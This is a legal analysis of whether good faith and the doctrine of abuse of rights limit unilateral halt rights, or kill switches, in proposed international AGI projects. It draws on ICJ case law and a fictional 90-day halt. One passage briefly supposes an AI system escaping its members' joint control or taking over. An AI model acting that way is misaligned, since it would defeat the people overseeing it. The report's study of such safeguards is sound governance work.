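# Abuse of rights and good faith as limits on halt powers in AI agreements

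## Good faith, halt rights and the question at issue

In international law, good faith is the duty to perform a treaty, and to use the rights it gives, honestly, reasonably and in keeping with its purpose. Many lawyers hold that international law also forbids the abuse of rights, which means using a genuine right arbitrarily, or for a purpose it was not meant to serve, in a way that harms others. Both ideas are relevant because some proposals for a joint international AI project include a halt right, which is a treaty right that would let a single member state stop all or part of the work without the others' consent.

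A halt right is a safety device that has to work fast, because a government that believes a training run is going wrong cannot wait for eight other governments to agree. That speed also makes the right easy to misuse. A government might stop the common project so that its own companies can catch up, and cite safety as a pretext. The question at issue is whether an international tribunal could later declare such a halt an abuse of right.

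### Treaty rights and the duty of good faith

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. A treaty right is something a state may do or demand because the other parties agreed to it. Without a treaty, no government has the right to switch off a computer in another country. A halt right is therefore a concession by the other parties, who accept in advance that the state holding it may stop work they want to continue.

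The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the general rules on treaties. A United Nations conference adopted it on 22 May 1969, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states through their general practice.

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention makes every treaty in force binding on its parties and requires them to perform it in good faith. Article 31 requires anyone interpreting a treaty to do so in good faith, starting from the ordinary meaning of its words in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose.

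Neither article mentions abuse of rights. Article 26 governs how states perform their treaty obligations, and a state that uses a halt power the treaty gives it is not obviously performing one. To apply Article 26 to a halt, a lawyer has to argue that performing a treaty includes using its rights fairly, because a member can undermine the agreement as thoroughly by misusing a right as by breaching an obligation.

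A tribunal could instead apply Article 31, reading the halt clause in light of the treaty's purpose and concluding that it never covered this sort of halt. The halting state would then have had no right to abuse, and the case would be one of ordinary breach. Under Article 26, the tribunal would find that the state had the right but used it wrongly. The other members may not care which article the tribunal applies, but the halting state will, because a ruling under Article 31 would narrow its right permanently, while one under Article 26 would condemn only a single use of it.

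Under Article 27, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, so a government could not excuse a wrongful halt by citing a national statute that required it.

A state can break a duty of good faith without any court having the power to hear the complaint. Within a country, courts have power over people whether or not they agree to be sued, because a constitution or legislature gave it to them. States are legally equal and have no legislature above them, so none has to answer to a court it has not accepted. Even the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented. They can consent after the dispute has begun, by a general declaration made beforehand, or through a compromissory clause, in which the parties to a treaty agree in advance to send disputes to a court or tribunal.

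### Halt rights in current proposals

The most concrete proposal for a halt right is in the philosopher Will MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. MacAskill defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation, and proposes nine founding states: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He calls the note work in progress on a line of research he does not plan to pursue, and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". No government has adopted the proposal, but it is specific enough to argue about.

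The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. The remaining equity would go to countries in good standing with the project and to later investors. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Half of the project's computing power would also be in the United States. This leaves the other eight exposed, so MacAskill proposes fitting the data centres with kill switches that every founding member's leadership can access. These are meant to guard against "defection" by the United States, for example if it took full control of the data centres once AGI existed.

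He does not explicitly say that one leadership could act alone, but that is the natural reading. He requires two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone can decrypt the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), which are encrypted as another safeguard, but he sets no such threshold for the switches. A guard against the United States would also be of little use if it needed American consent.

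The plain-English draft of the treaty in the note's appendix omits the switches, so it sets no conditions for using them and no duty to explain their use. It also has no dispute procedure. The closest provision lists enforcement of the project's agreements among the major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes. The United States, with 52%, could block any such decision. If a smaller founder stopped the project for selfish reasons, the other members could put the matter to a vote if the United States agreed, but they could not take it to a judge.

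The draft's silence also makes it hard to determine the purpose of the halt right, which matters under both of the articles on good faith. MacAskill's stated reason for the switches is only to guard against an American takeover, so a member that stopped a run because of an honest safety worry, with no sign of a takeover, would be using them for something else. Elsewhere in the note, though, he puts great value on being able to pause development, even if only for some months, and the draft preamble commits the project to AGI that developers have tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it. A tribunal with only the treaty text would probably find the safety purpose but miss the purpose of preventing a takeover, which appears only in the accompanying argument.

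Some technical proposals would create similar powers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes proposals from Aarne and Petrie and from Scher and Thiergart in which the signatories jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any one of them could then halt development by withholding its key. Finke hopes for such infrastructure but assumes that states will lack it, and works instead from a cap on the computing power used in training, like the one in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.

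A halt right differs from the right to leave a treaty, which is one of several ways out of an agreement that Finke considers. A state that halts stops everyone while keeping its membership and vote, whereas withdrawal frees the departing state and lets the others carry on. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement limiting AI, which is long enough for the others to adjust. A 90-day halt could begin without notice and end before four months had passed.

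### Where AI diplomacy stands

No joint project of this kind exists, and as of early December 2026 no AI agreement in force appears to contain a halt right. Governments have so far agreed to much less.

In September President Trump and President Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel might one day be used to warn about a training run, but it gives neither government the power to stop one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump argued that rules might hold back innovation, and Xi wanted people to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent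 says* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders want a human involved in any major military operation. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The United Nations is at an earlier stage still. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit ended with a call to action on investment in the Global South. In the United States, Trump has preferred agreements with companies. Several executives signed one in September that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation.

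The one treaty text that a lawyer might search for a halt right is the convention on AI that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch government's list of parties, Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and the list gave no date of entry into force.

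Ratifying the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) would not create a halt right anyway. In the version that the organisation's ministers sent to its parliamentary assembly, Article 3 excludes national defence and most research and development on systems not yet available for use. The second exclusion would usually cover a training run. Article 16 comes closer to a halt right, since it requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI where "it considers" them incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But this only obliges a party to think about its own restrictions, and gives it no power over a project shared with others. A halt clause could easily borrow the phrase "it considers", so this report returns to it later.

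### The example halt

Since no state has ever used a halt right over an AI project, the argument needs an invented case. The facts below are fictional.

Nine states run a joint AI project under a treaty that contains a halt right. One of them stops a training run for 90 days, citing a worrying test result, while its national developer continues a comparable run throughout. The government publishes a two-page statement of reasons and refuses the other members' request for a joint technical review. The delay costs the other eight states a combined $20 million a day, or $1.8 billion in total.

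Under MacAskill's draft, a member may train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation) only with the project's approval, and must accept oversight of the run. In the example, the project approved the national developer's run before the halt. Without that approval, the run would clearly breach the agreement, and the other members would have little need to argue abuse of rights.

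No leaked memo shows that the test result was an excuse, so the other eight can judge only by the government's conduct, and an innocent government might have behaved in much the same way. The dangerous result may have come from a training method that only the joint run uses. A government might refuse a joint review because its testers relied on secret intelligence, and write only two pages because it was in a hurry. But a government frightened by a test result would ordinarily want to know whether its own developer's model gives the same result, and it would have gained by letting others check its work. The facts raise suspicion without settling whether the halt was in good faith, and the same would probably be true of a real halt.

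### Three wordings of the clause

How much the halting state has to justify depends first on the treaty's wording. The three texts below are also invented, and the last two differ by three words.

| Clause | Text | When the right exists |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | "Any member may suspend training." | Always |
| Risk-based | "Any member may suspend training where the run poses a serious danger of loss of human control." | When the danger exists, as judged by an outsider |
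| Self-judging | "Any member may suspend training where it considers that the run poses a serious danger of loss of human control." | When the state itself considers that there is a danger |

MacAskill's kill switches are closest to the unconditional clause, if only because he wrote down no conditions. Under that clause, the only requirement is membership, which the halting state in the example meets. The other eight members cannot argue that it lacked the right to halt, so the dispute depends on whether good faith limits a right that has no stated limits.

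The risk-based clause resembles a proposal in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how a project run by the US government alone might protect itself. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends clear risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, and would let both technical staff and leadership call an emergency pause. If a treaty included such thresholds, an outsider could check a halt against them. If the worrying test result fell short of the thresholds, the state would have had no right to halt, and no one would need to judge its good faith.

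The thresholds are hard to write. Hastings-Woodhouse found in September 2025 that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks often defined their thresholds poorly. Only xAI had named the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities, and it had not set the scores that would trigger a response. If a treaty used a phrase like "serious danger", the tribunal would have to define the threshold itself.

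Under a self-judging clause, a tribunal would no longer ask directly whether the run was dangerous. It might still ask whether the government really considered it dangerous, and the comparable run at home could then count against the halting state. Whether a tribunal may ask even that is disputed. Governments still have a good reason to want this wording, since few would give an outside panel the last word on a danger they believe to be catastrophic.

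### The argument in five premises

The argument that a tribunal could declare the example halt an abuse of right, and that such a declaration would be worth the trouble, has five premises.

1. Good faith limits the use of a halt right even when the state has met the conditions of the clause.
2. The wording of the clause does not remove that limit.
3. The complaining states can prove an improper purpose or an unreasonable use.
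4. A tribunal has jurisdiction over the dispute.
5. A ruling after the fact has a useful effect.

The conclusion depends on all five claims, but they differ in kind. The first is about general international law and is either true for every treaty or for none. The second needs a separate argument for each of the three wordings. An opponent can accept that good faith limits treaty rights in general and still maintain that nine governments that wrote only "any member may suspend training" meant to leave the decision to each government.

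In the example, the halting state holds most of the evidence. It has the test result and the records of why it acted, and it has refused the review that would have let the others see them. The eight can show the comparable run and the cost. How much proof the third premise requires depends on whether a tribunal would infer a bad motive from those facts, and whether it would need to find one at all if the halt was unreasonable on its face.

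Jurisdiction depends almost entirely on how the agreement is drafted. MacAskill's text would not establish jurisdiction, though one added clause could. Without that clause, if the halting state broke its duty of good faith, the other eight states could say so publicly or retaliate within the law, but they would need its consent to get a judgment.

Ninety days is a short time in litigation, so by the time judges decided the case, the run would have resumed or a rival would have overtaken it. The ruling could then be useful only through compensation for some part of the $1.8 billion, or through its effect on the next government able to order a halt. That effect could also be harmful, because a government that fears a later judgment may hesitate to order a halt it honestly believes is necessary.

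## What abuse of rights means and whether it is a rule

The doctrine of abuse of rights concerns acts that a state was formally entitled to perform. *Abuse of Rights* (Kiss, 2006), a reference article by a French scholar who wrote an influential 1953 book on the subject, defines abuse as exercising a right in a way that impedes other states from enjoying their own rights, or for an end different from the one the right exists to serve. Another state must also suffer injury. The definition assumes that the state holds the right it misuses, so a government that halted a project whose treaty contained no halt right would not be committing an abuse of rights.

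French judges developed the doctrine of abuse of rights in disputes between neighbours, as Roulet (1958) recounts in *Le caractère artificiel de la théorie de l'abus de droit*, a Swiss thesis that rejects the doctrine for international law. The civil code let owners do as they liked with their land. But in 1855 the appeal court at Colmar made a man demolish a false chimney he had built only to block his neighbour's light. A year later the appeal court at Lyon held a landowner liable for reducing the flow of his neighbours' mineral springs by drilling for extra water, which he did not need and threw away. Roulet draws three tests from these and later cases: an intention to harm, the lack of any personal interest, and damage far greater than the advantage gained. French scholars, above all Louis Josserand, added a test of purpose, under which an owner abuses a right by using it against its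 social function.

### Spite, improper purpose and disproportionate loss

The narrowest form of abuse is spite, which means using a right only to harm someone. Article 226 of the German Civil Code prohibits exercising a right when the only possible purpose is to damage another person. It would clearly not prohibit the example halt, because the halting state's own developer gains 90 days on the joint project. The example is closer to a later French case, in which a landowner put up wooden structures topped with iron spikes to damage airships flying from the land next door, hoping that the neighbour would buy him out at an inflated price. France's highest civil court found an abuse even though his aim was to make money. A government that slows a joint run so that its own company can catch up is also harming others to gain something.

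The international doctrine of abuse of rights covered spiteful uses of a right from the start. Nikolaos Politis, a Greek jurist and former foreign minister, introduced it in lectures at The Hague in 1925. According to Lauterpacht's *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933), Politis adopted the doctrine in the form that French courts applied and French writers had developed, which would include all the tests above.

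Improper purpose means using a right for something other than what it is for. Taylor (1972), in *The Content of the Rule Against Abuse of Rights in International Law*, treated improper purpose as almost the whole of the doctrine. Taylor borrowed the categories that English courts use to review decisions by officials, and concluded that no one may use a power "for a reason, actual or inferred, which is contrary to the purpose" of that power. Because the reason can be inferred, a tribunal does not have to find out what a minister was really thinking. It asks instead whether the state would have acted as it did without an improper reason.

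In the example, the question is whether the government would have stopped the joint run for 90 days, left its own developer running and refused a review if it had not wanted that developer to catch up. The halt fits this form of abuse better than the others, provided that the tribunal can establish the purpose of the halt right.

The third form covers arbitrary use that causes others a loss out of proportion to the benefit. Lauterpacht, who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, emphasized this form most. He regarded spite as only one aspect of the problem. He held that the use of a right is abusive when it sacrifices an important interest to a less important one, even if the holder means no harm.

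Kiss accepts a similar idea but divides it into separate kinds of abuse. Where states' rights collide, as over a shared river, he finds an abuse only if the injury to one exceeds the benefit to the other. He treats arbitrary use as a separate kind that requires no bad faith, and he also accepts improper purpose as a form of abuse. Taylor rejects any test based on effects alone. He excludes the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, a pollution dispute between the United States and Canada, because the outcome did not depend on anyone's reasons for acting. Other writers cite it as a leading example of abuse.

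The Canadian scholar Michael Byers's view is probably closer to Lauterpacht's. In a 2002 article he recommended the doctrine for cross-border pollution, shrinking fish and whale stocks, Antarctica and outer space, all areas where one state's use leaves less for others. Bin Cheng's view is harder to classify. His 1953 book on general principles of law is a standard citation for the doctrine, but he discussed it under the heading of good faith in the exercise of rights and later declined to take a position on its place in international law.

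Disproportion is a weaker argument than it looks for the eight complaining states, which lost $1.8 billion, because the benefit of a halt depends on the danger it averts. Suppose that losing control of the system would have cost the world $1 trillion. The halt's expected benefit would then exceed the states' losses if it lowered the probability of that outcome by more than 0.18 percentage points ($1.8 billion divided by $1 trillion). Almost any credible warning would meet that standard. A tribunal would have to estimate the danger for itself, the task judges are least equipped for.

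The eight would do better to argue that the government had a cheaper option. Some national laws find an abuse when the holder of a right could have used it in several equally beneficial ways and chose a harmful one. A ten-day halt with a joint review would have cost $200 million, and the government could have extended it if the review confirmed the danger. The government would need to explain why this shorter halt would not have protected it just as well.

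The eight could also call the halt arbitrary. In a 1903 arbitration against Venezuela over the expulsion of a foreigner named Boffolo, the arbitrator held that a state must be ready to give an international tribunal its reason for an expulsion, and must accept the consequences if the reason is inadequate or missing. Lauterpacht counts this as an early application of the doctrine. The halting state has given a two-page reason but has not let anyone check it.

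### Neighbouring ideas

Much of what people call abuse of rights is simply breach of an obligation. Paulsson's *El abuso del derecho como principio de derecho internacional* (2021), an article based on his 2020 book against the doctrine, gives the example of the 1997 United Nations convention on shared rivers, which obliges states to take vital human needs into account when uses of a river conflict. A state that ignores those needs has broken the treaty, and a judge has no reason to ask whether it also abused its sovereignty.

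Misuse of a public power, which French lawyers call *détournement de pouvoir*, occurs when an official uses a power they hold for the wrong purpose. Taylor describes the case of Chuinard, an employee of the European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN). The organisation could abolish posts to reduce staff and costs. Its director abolished Chuinard's post to get rid of him, and an administrative tribunal held that this misused the power. Chuinard still lost, because he had turned down a suitable alternative post and the tribunal did not regard his dismissal as a consequence of the misuse.

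This is the improper-purpose form of abuse applied to officials. It is easier to apply to officials than to states, because an official usually receives a power for a limited task, whereas most rights of states have no assigned task.

Estoppel prevents a state from going back on a clear statement that others have relied on to their detriment. If the halting state had assured the other members in writing that it would not stop this run, and they had bought computing time because of that assurance, they could invoke estoppel whatever the state's motive for the halt.

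Abuse of court process concerns the litigation, not the act in dispute. It might arise if one of the eight brought the same claim before three tribunals in turn, simply to wear the halting state down. Unclean hands concerns the complaining state's own misconduct. If one of the eight had secretly trained a model above the project's limit, the halting state might argue that the violator had forfeited the right to complain. Lawyers disagree about whether international law recognises the unclean hands defence.

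### The case for a rule

Lauterpacht's main argument is that in any legal order the community confers rights on its members, so it cannot be indifferent when a member uses them against the community's interests. In his view, anyone who denies this for international law must hold that states' rights come from their own will and power, and not from law.

He adds that the doctrine matters more between states than within them. National legislatures and courts have turned the common abuses into specific wrongs, such as nuisance, so they seldom need the general doctrine. International law has no legislature to do this, so judges have to. In a later book (1958), he warned that judges should use the doctrine with "studied restraint", since it gives them something close to the power to make law.

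The premise that the community confers rights is open to doubt for sovereignty, which many states would say they had before an international community existed to grant it. The premise is much more convincing for a halt right, because eight other governments gave the halting state a power over their joint property that it would not otherwise have had, and they presumably did so for a reason.

Lauterpacht would let a judge restrict an established right because some other interest had become more important. Governments that had bargained over the exact wording of a halt clause might not want a judge to reweigh the interests behind it.

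Kiss is more cautious. He considers that, on the whole, international law prohibits abuse of rights, but concedes that not everyone accepts this as a general rule. He writes that nobody contests the prohibition within international institutions. For example, the founding treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community let a court annul abusive vetoes by member states over appointments to the Community's executive.

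A joint AI project with members, votes and governing bodies would probably count as an international institution. The example halt would then fall in the area where Kiss thinks the prohibition is strongest. But he has less evidence for member states than for the institutions themselves. By his own account, most findings of abuse concern how organisations treat their staff. For member states, he relies largely on dissenting judges and on treaties that expressly provide for review. Such treaties may show that review for abuse is workable, but they can also suggest that states must specifically agree to it.

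Taylor gives a better reason to think that a halt right is reviewable. He expected the improper-purpose test to have little effect on states, because it works only where someone has conferred a power in fairly precise terms, and states hold few such powers. His main example was South Africa's power to govern South West Africa (now Namibia) under an international mandate, which required it to promote the inhabitants' well-being. A halt right is also a conferred power, so the test could apply to it, although a clause that grants the right unconditionally would lack the precise terms the test requires.

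### The case against a rule

Critics first complain that nobody has settled what counts as abuse. Paulsson, a leading arbitrator, collected 34 criteria from legislation, judgments and scholarship. *Abuse of Rights in Investment Disputes* (Garibaldi, 2021) reduces those most common in national law to six: sole intention to harm, lack of self-interest, choice of a harmful alternative, bad faith, flagrant disproportion, and inconsistency with the right's purpose.

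These criteria can give opposite answers on the same facts. The example halt is not abusive if the test is sole intention to harm, but it probably is if the test is purpose and the government was trying to help its own developer. Roulet thought it pointless to cure the vagueness of international law by adding another vague principle. He also feared that governments would avoid international courts if judges could use such a principle against them. He considered this risk small because judges would be cautious, but he thought the benefit was too small to justify it.

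National laws do not agree on the doctrine either. This matters because supporters often claim that abuse of rights is one of the "general principles of law recognized by civilized nations", which the statute of the International Court lists among the sources of international law. Germany's code has the narrow rule on spite, whereas Switzerland's denies protection to any manifest abuse of a right. In England, the judges in *Bradford v Pickles* (1895) held that a landowner may drain his neighbour's water supply even out of malice, although French courts had found owners liable on very similar facts.

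Lauterpacht replied that the difference is mostly one of vocabulary, since English law prevents abuses through many specific wrongs. Garibaldi objects that although every legal system restricts rights somehow, it does not follow that they all share one general doctrine. He compares the inference to arguing that because all Greeks have mothers and Helen is a mother, Helen is the mother of all Greeks. The critics have the stronger argument here, because separate rules about noise, water and smoke do not give an international judge a test for a halted training run.

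Official attempts to write the doctrine down have also failed. The United Nations' International Law Commission worked for decades on a general statement of when states are responsible for wrongful acts. One of its rapporteurs proposed including abuse of rights, but his successor opposed it, and the text the Commission adopted in 2001 leaves it out. Paulsson notes in *The Challenge of Establishing Universal Principles* (2020) that the International Court has never decided a case on the basis of abuse of right.

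The remaining argument for a rule against abuse of rights is that it follows from good faith, a principle everyone accepts. Paulsson (2020) denies this in *An Idealistic but Troublesome Impulse*. Garibaldi's reasoning is that the Vienna Convention's duty of good faith covers obligations and interpretation, whereas a right leaves a state free to choose. Extending that duty to every free choice would, on this view, greatly reduce states' freedom to do whatever the law does not forbid.

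Garibaldi had once accepted the opposite view in a dissenting opinion, but changed his mind after reading Paulsson's book and reviewing the evidence again. He discloses that he had represented investors in two arbitrations where related questions came up, so he is not a wholly detached observer.

But the critics concede more than their conclusions suggest. Garibaldi accepts that when a state has a right within the framework of an obligation, using the right in bad faith means performing the obligation in bad faith. Paulsson gives the example of an employer whose contract allows him to move staff between workplaces. The employer sends an unwanted employee somewhere she will never accept, so that she resigns and he avoids paying severance. Paulsson agrees that the employer is in the wrong, but says that the employer has failed to perform the contract in good faith and that calling this an abuse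 of rights adds nothing.

A treaty for a joint AI project would normally oblige its members to contribute to the work and cooperate in it. If a member halted the work to help its own company, even these critics could condemn the halt for undermining those duties. Good faith could therefore limit a halt right even if abuse of rights is not a general rule. The argument would be weaker under a treaty that imposed few duties on its members, because a halt would have little to undermine.

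### Whether the doctrine adds anything

The French jurist Marcel Planiol thought the idea of abuse of rights was confused, because one act cannot be both lawful and unlawful. In his words, "the right stops when the abuse starts". On this view, a state that halts the joint run to help its company never had a right to that halt, so a judge need only find that it broke the treaty.

Garibaldi, though hostile to the doctrine, answers the logical point. A statement about a right always refers to some body of rules, and whether it is true can change when a lawyer considers more rules. The clause "any member may suspend training" permits the example halt when read alone, but may not when read with a general ban on abuse. When lawyers say that a state abused its right, they mean that the narrower set of rules allowed the act and the wider set did not. On this reading, the doctrine is useful because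 it helps a judge decide where the right ends.

The doctrine is much less useful to a government deciding whether to halt. Garibaldi points out that if the test of abuse is vague enough, no one can know where the right ends until a judge has ruled. That uncertainty is tolerable in a dispute over a chimney, but it is a serious defect in a halt power, because an official who has only an hour to decide needs to know in advance what the law allows.

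The legal scholar Georg Schwarzenberger made a related objection in a 1956 lecture, which Paulsson discusses at length. He argued that when a state acts under false pretences, some fact on which the right depends is usually missing. The tribunal should therefore ignore the pretence and apply the ordinary rule to the true facts, rather than suppose that the state had a right and abused it.

Whether he is correct depends on the wording of the halt clause. His approach works for a risk-based clause, and for a self-judging one if a tribunal may ask what the government really believed. It fails for an unconditional clause, because the right to halt does not depend on any fact the government could misrepresent. The complaining states would then have to rely on good faith or abuse of rights.

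### The purpose of a kill switch

To apply the improper-purpose test, a tribunal must know what the halt right is for. MacAskill's kill switches are meant to guard against an American takeover, but that purpose appears only in his note, not in the draft treaty. A tribunal would therefore find it hard to decide whether a member abused its right if it used its switch out of an honest fear of the model when nobody was attempting a takeover.

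Taylor's article suggests how a tribunal might identify the purpose of a power. If a treaty describes the power in any detail, the tribunal finds the purpose by ordinary interpretation. If it doesn't, the tribunal looks to the nature of the power and of the rights it affects. Sometimes neither method yields a definite purpose, and the tribunal can only rule out certain bad ones.

Tribunals have done this with expropriation. International law lets a state take foreigners' property only for reasons of public utility. That standard is too vague to enforce directly, so tribunals condemn takings for private profit or for almost purely discriminatory reasons. In one Cuban case, 150 men tore down the buildings on a landowner's property the day after a preliminary court order, and the authorities then gave the land to a local associate for an amusement park.

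If the switch exists only to stop a takeover, an honest safety halt is outside its purpose. Under Kiss's definition, the halt would be an abuse because the member pursued a different end and injured the others. Taylor's formula is slightly more lenient. It covers only reasons "contrary to" the purpose, and preventing an AI disaster does not conflict with preventing a takeover. But Taylor did not always apply it so leniently. In discussing South West Africa, he treated a concern as improper because it was outside the scope of the mandate.

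This narrow reading would make the example halt easy to condemn. The government said it was acting on a worrying test result, and Taylor holds that a state cannot later disown its stated reasons, so the eight would not need to prove a pretext. But they could use the same reasoning to condemn a government that was telling the truth and had good grounds for alarm, and the founders of a project committed to safe AI would hardly have wanted that.

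The distribution of the switches also counts against the narrow reading. MacAskill would give access to the leadership of every founding member, including the United States, and a switch held by the US government does not protect against that government. A tribunal could reasonably infer the wider purpose of letting any member stop the project once it is escaping the members' joint control, whether a government or the AI system itself is taking over. That purpose would cover an honest safety halt but not a halt to help a national company. This is the most sensible reading of the proposal, though it requires judges to construct a purpose that nobody wrote down. Garibaldi objects to purpose tests for this reason, arguing that they replace the right-holder's state of mind with the judge's.

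The halting state would argue that the switch has no particular purpose, and that an unconditional clause leaves each member free to act for any reason. Taylor accepts that some powers can be used for any reason. For example, when a state decides whether to take up a citizen's claim against another country, no reason is legally improper, so there can be no abuse. If a halt right belonged in that category, a tribunal could at most borrow the ban on private profit from the expropriation cases. Even that ban might not cover the example halt, because a government can say that helping its leading AI developer, unlike giving a friend an amusement park, serves a national economic interest.

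The negotiators could avoid most of this difficulty with one sentence in the treaty saying that members may halt the work to prevent loss of control by a person, a state or an AI system, but not for commercial advantage. Any government that wanted to be free to halt for other reasons would have to ask for that openly, while the others could still refuse to join.

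## How the International Court of Justice has treated abuse of rights

The Permanent Court of International Justice accepted in 1926 that a state could misuse a treaty right. Its successor, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), has kept that possibility open, but neither court had decided a case on that basis by mid-2024. Their judgments still bear on the example halt, because the ICJ ruled in 2020 on a power much like a halt right and in 2023 set out a fairly clear test for abuse. The ICJ has also said that good faith cannot create an obligation where none exists, which is the most serious legal objection to the argument.

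### The Permanent Court's two cases

The 1926 case was about Germany's right to sell state property in the part of Upper Silesia that passed to Poland after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles entitled Poland to that property, but before the transfer Germany sold a nitrate factory at Chorzów to a private company, and Poland refused to recognise the sale. The Permanent Court held that Germany was free to dispose of its property until sovereignty actually passed, and that "only a misuse of this right" could make a sale a breach of the treaty. It added that misuse "cannot be presumed", so the state alleging it has to prove it. Poland had not proved misuse, so it lost on this point.

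According to the headnote in *Case Concerning Certain German Interests in Upper Silesia* (2021), Germany had the right to sell property in the course of normal administration. This suggests that Germany could go on selling surplus buildings as it always had, but would misuse its right if it sold every railway and factory in its last week of control to leave Poland with nothing.

The other case was *Zones franches de Haute-Savoie et du Pays de Gex*. Treaties of 1815 and 1816 kept the French customs line back from the Swiss border around Geneva, which created zones that Swiss trade could enter freely. France wanted to abolish the zones, but the Permanent Court held in its final judgment in 1932 that France could not do so without Switzerland's consent.

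France could still apply its own tax laws in the zones, which left a loophole. In an earlier order, the Permanent Court had made an exception for abuse of a right but refused to presume that France would abuse its rights (*Free Zones of Upper Savoy and the District of Gex*, 1930, reproduced on Trans-Lex). The judges explained in 1932 that France could not escape its duty to maintain the zones by putting up a customs barrier "under the guise of a control cordon", but they did not find that France had done this (quoted in Lo Giacco, 2024, *Exercising Discretion Against the General Interest*).

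In both cases, the misuse would have defeated a treaty obligation. Germany had to leave its state property to Poland, and France had to keep its customs line away from the border. The Permanent Court was guarding against disguised breaches of those obligations. Its concern was narrower than Lauterpacht's general ban on using rights against the community's interests, and close to what Paulsson and Garibaldi both concede, that a state can break an obligation by using a related right in bad faith.

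### A mansion in Paris

Lo Giacco, a legal scholar at Leiden University, repeats Michael Byers's observation that the ICJ has never clearly endorsed the doctrine of abuse of rights but has never rejected it. Individual judges have gone further. In a 1955 separate opinion on South Africa's right to disregard United Nations recommendations about South West Africa, Lauterpacht wrote that a government which persistently disregarded them might cross an "imperceptible line" between using that right and abusing it.

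The ICJ set out a more useful rule in 1952, when it held that customs officials in Morocco must act reasonably and in good faith in using their power to value imported goods. It has since applied the same standard to other discretionary treaty powers, as in *Djibouti v. France*, a 2008 case about legal assistance between states. The most important application for a halt right came in a dispute over a mansion at 42 Avenue Foch in Paris.

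French investigators searched the building on 28 September and 3 October 2011 and seized luxury cars belonging to Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, a senior politician from Equatorial Guinea who later became its vice-president. On 4 October the country's embassy told France that the building was part of its diplomatic mission, and paper signs saying so went up the same day. If the building was part of the mission, French police could not enter it without permission. Equatorial Guinea later sued France for violating its diplomatic rights.

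France replied that Equatorial Guinea was abusing those rights by suddenly turning a private home into an embassy and repeatedly promoting its owner, to protect both from a criminal case. France's evidence included a February 2012 letter in which Equatorial Guinea's president said the owner had sold the building to the state because he was under pressure.

In *Immunities and Criminal Proceedings* (2018), France asked the ICJ to dismiss Equatorial Guinea's claim at the outset, and fourteen of the fifteen judges refused. They held that abuse of rights cannot block a claim at the preliminary stage when the parties still dispute whether the right exists, because the Court must decide that question at the merits stage, when it rules on who is right. Abuse of process can block a claim early, but only in exceptional circumstances and on clear evidence. Russia raised that objection against Ukraine,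 partly because Ukraine had allegedly organized many other states to intervene, and the ICJ (2024) rejected it by fifteen votes to one. A halting state could therefore expect little success if it objected that eight governments had joined forces against it in court. But the eight would have to argue the whole case before they got a ruling on whether the halt was an abuse, which could take years. Equatorial Guinea filed its claim in June 2016 and received its final judgment in December 2020.

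France won that judgment on another ground. The ICJ (2020) interpreted the convention on diplomatic relations to mean that a state cannot impose an embassy building on a host that objects. One of its reasons was that the opposite reading would expose hosts to "potential misuse" of diplomatic privileges. The Court dealt with the danger of abuse by defining the right narrowly, in line with Planiol's view, so it did not need to find that an abuse had occurred.

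The Court then held that the host state's power to object was "not unlimited", even though the convention does not mention this power. A state must use a discretionary treaty power reasonably and in good faith, so France's objection had to be timely and could not be arbitrary. It also could not be discriminatory, because the convention has an article prohibiting discrimination. The American Society of International Law quotes the Court's finding that France had met all these conditions.

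A host state's power to reject an embassy building closely resembles a halt right under an unconditional clause. The host needs no one's consent to stop what another state wants to do, and the treaty sets no conditions. The 2020 judgment is therefore good authority for the argument's first premise, that good faith limits a right even when its holder has met every stated condition. It also supports the second premise for the unconditional clause, because the Court did not treat silence in the text as permission to act arbitrarily.

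A test of arbitrariness would suit the eight complaining states because they would not have to prove the government's motives. During the case, France argued that a state alleging discrimination must at least show that French officials had reacted differently to similar facts. The example halt offers such a comparison, since the government stopped the joint run and let a comparable one continue at home. If the government could point to a dangerous training method that only the joint run used, the halt would not be arbitrary. Without such an explanation, the difference in treatment would be hard to defend.

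Timing could also matter. A halt would look timely if it came within hours of a worrying test, but not if it came two months later, just as the joint model overtook the national developer's.

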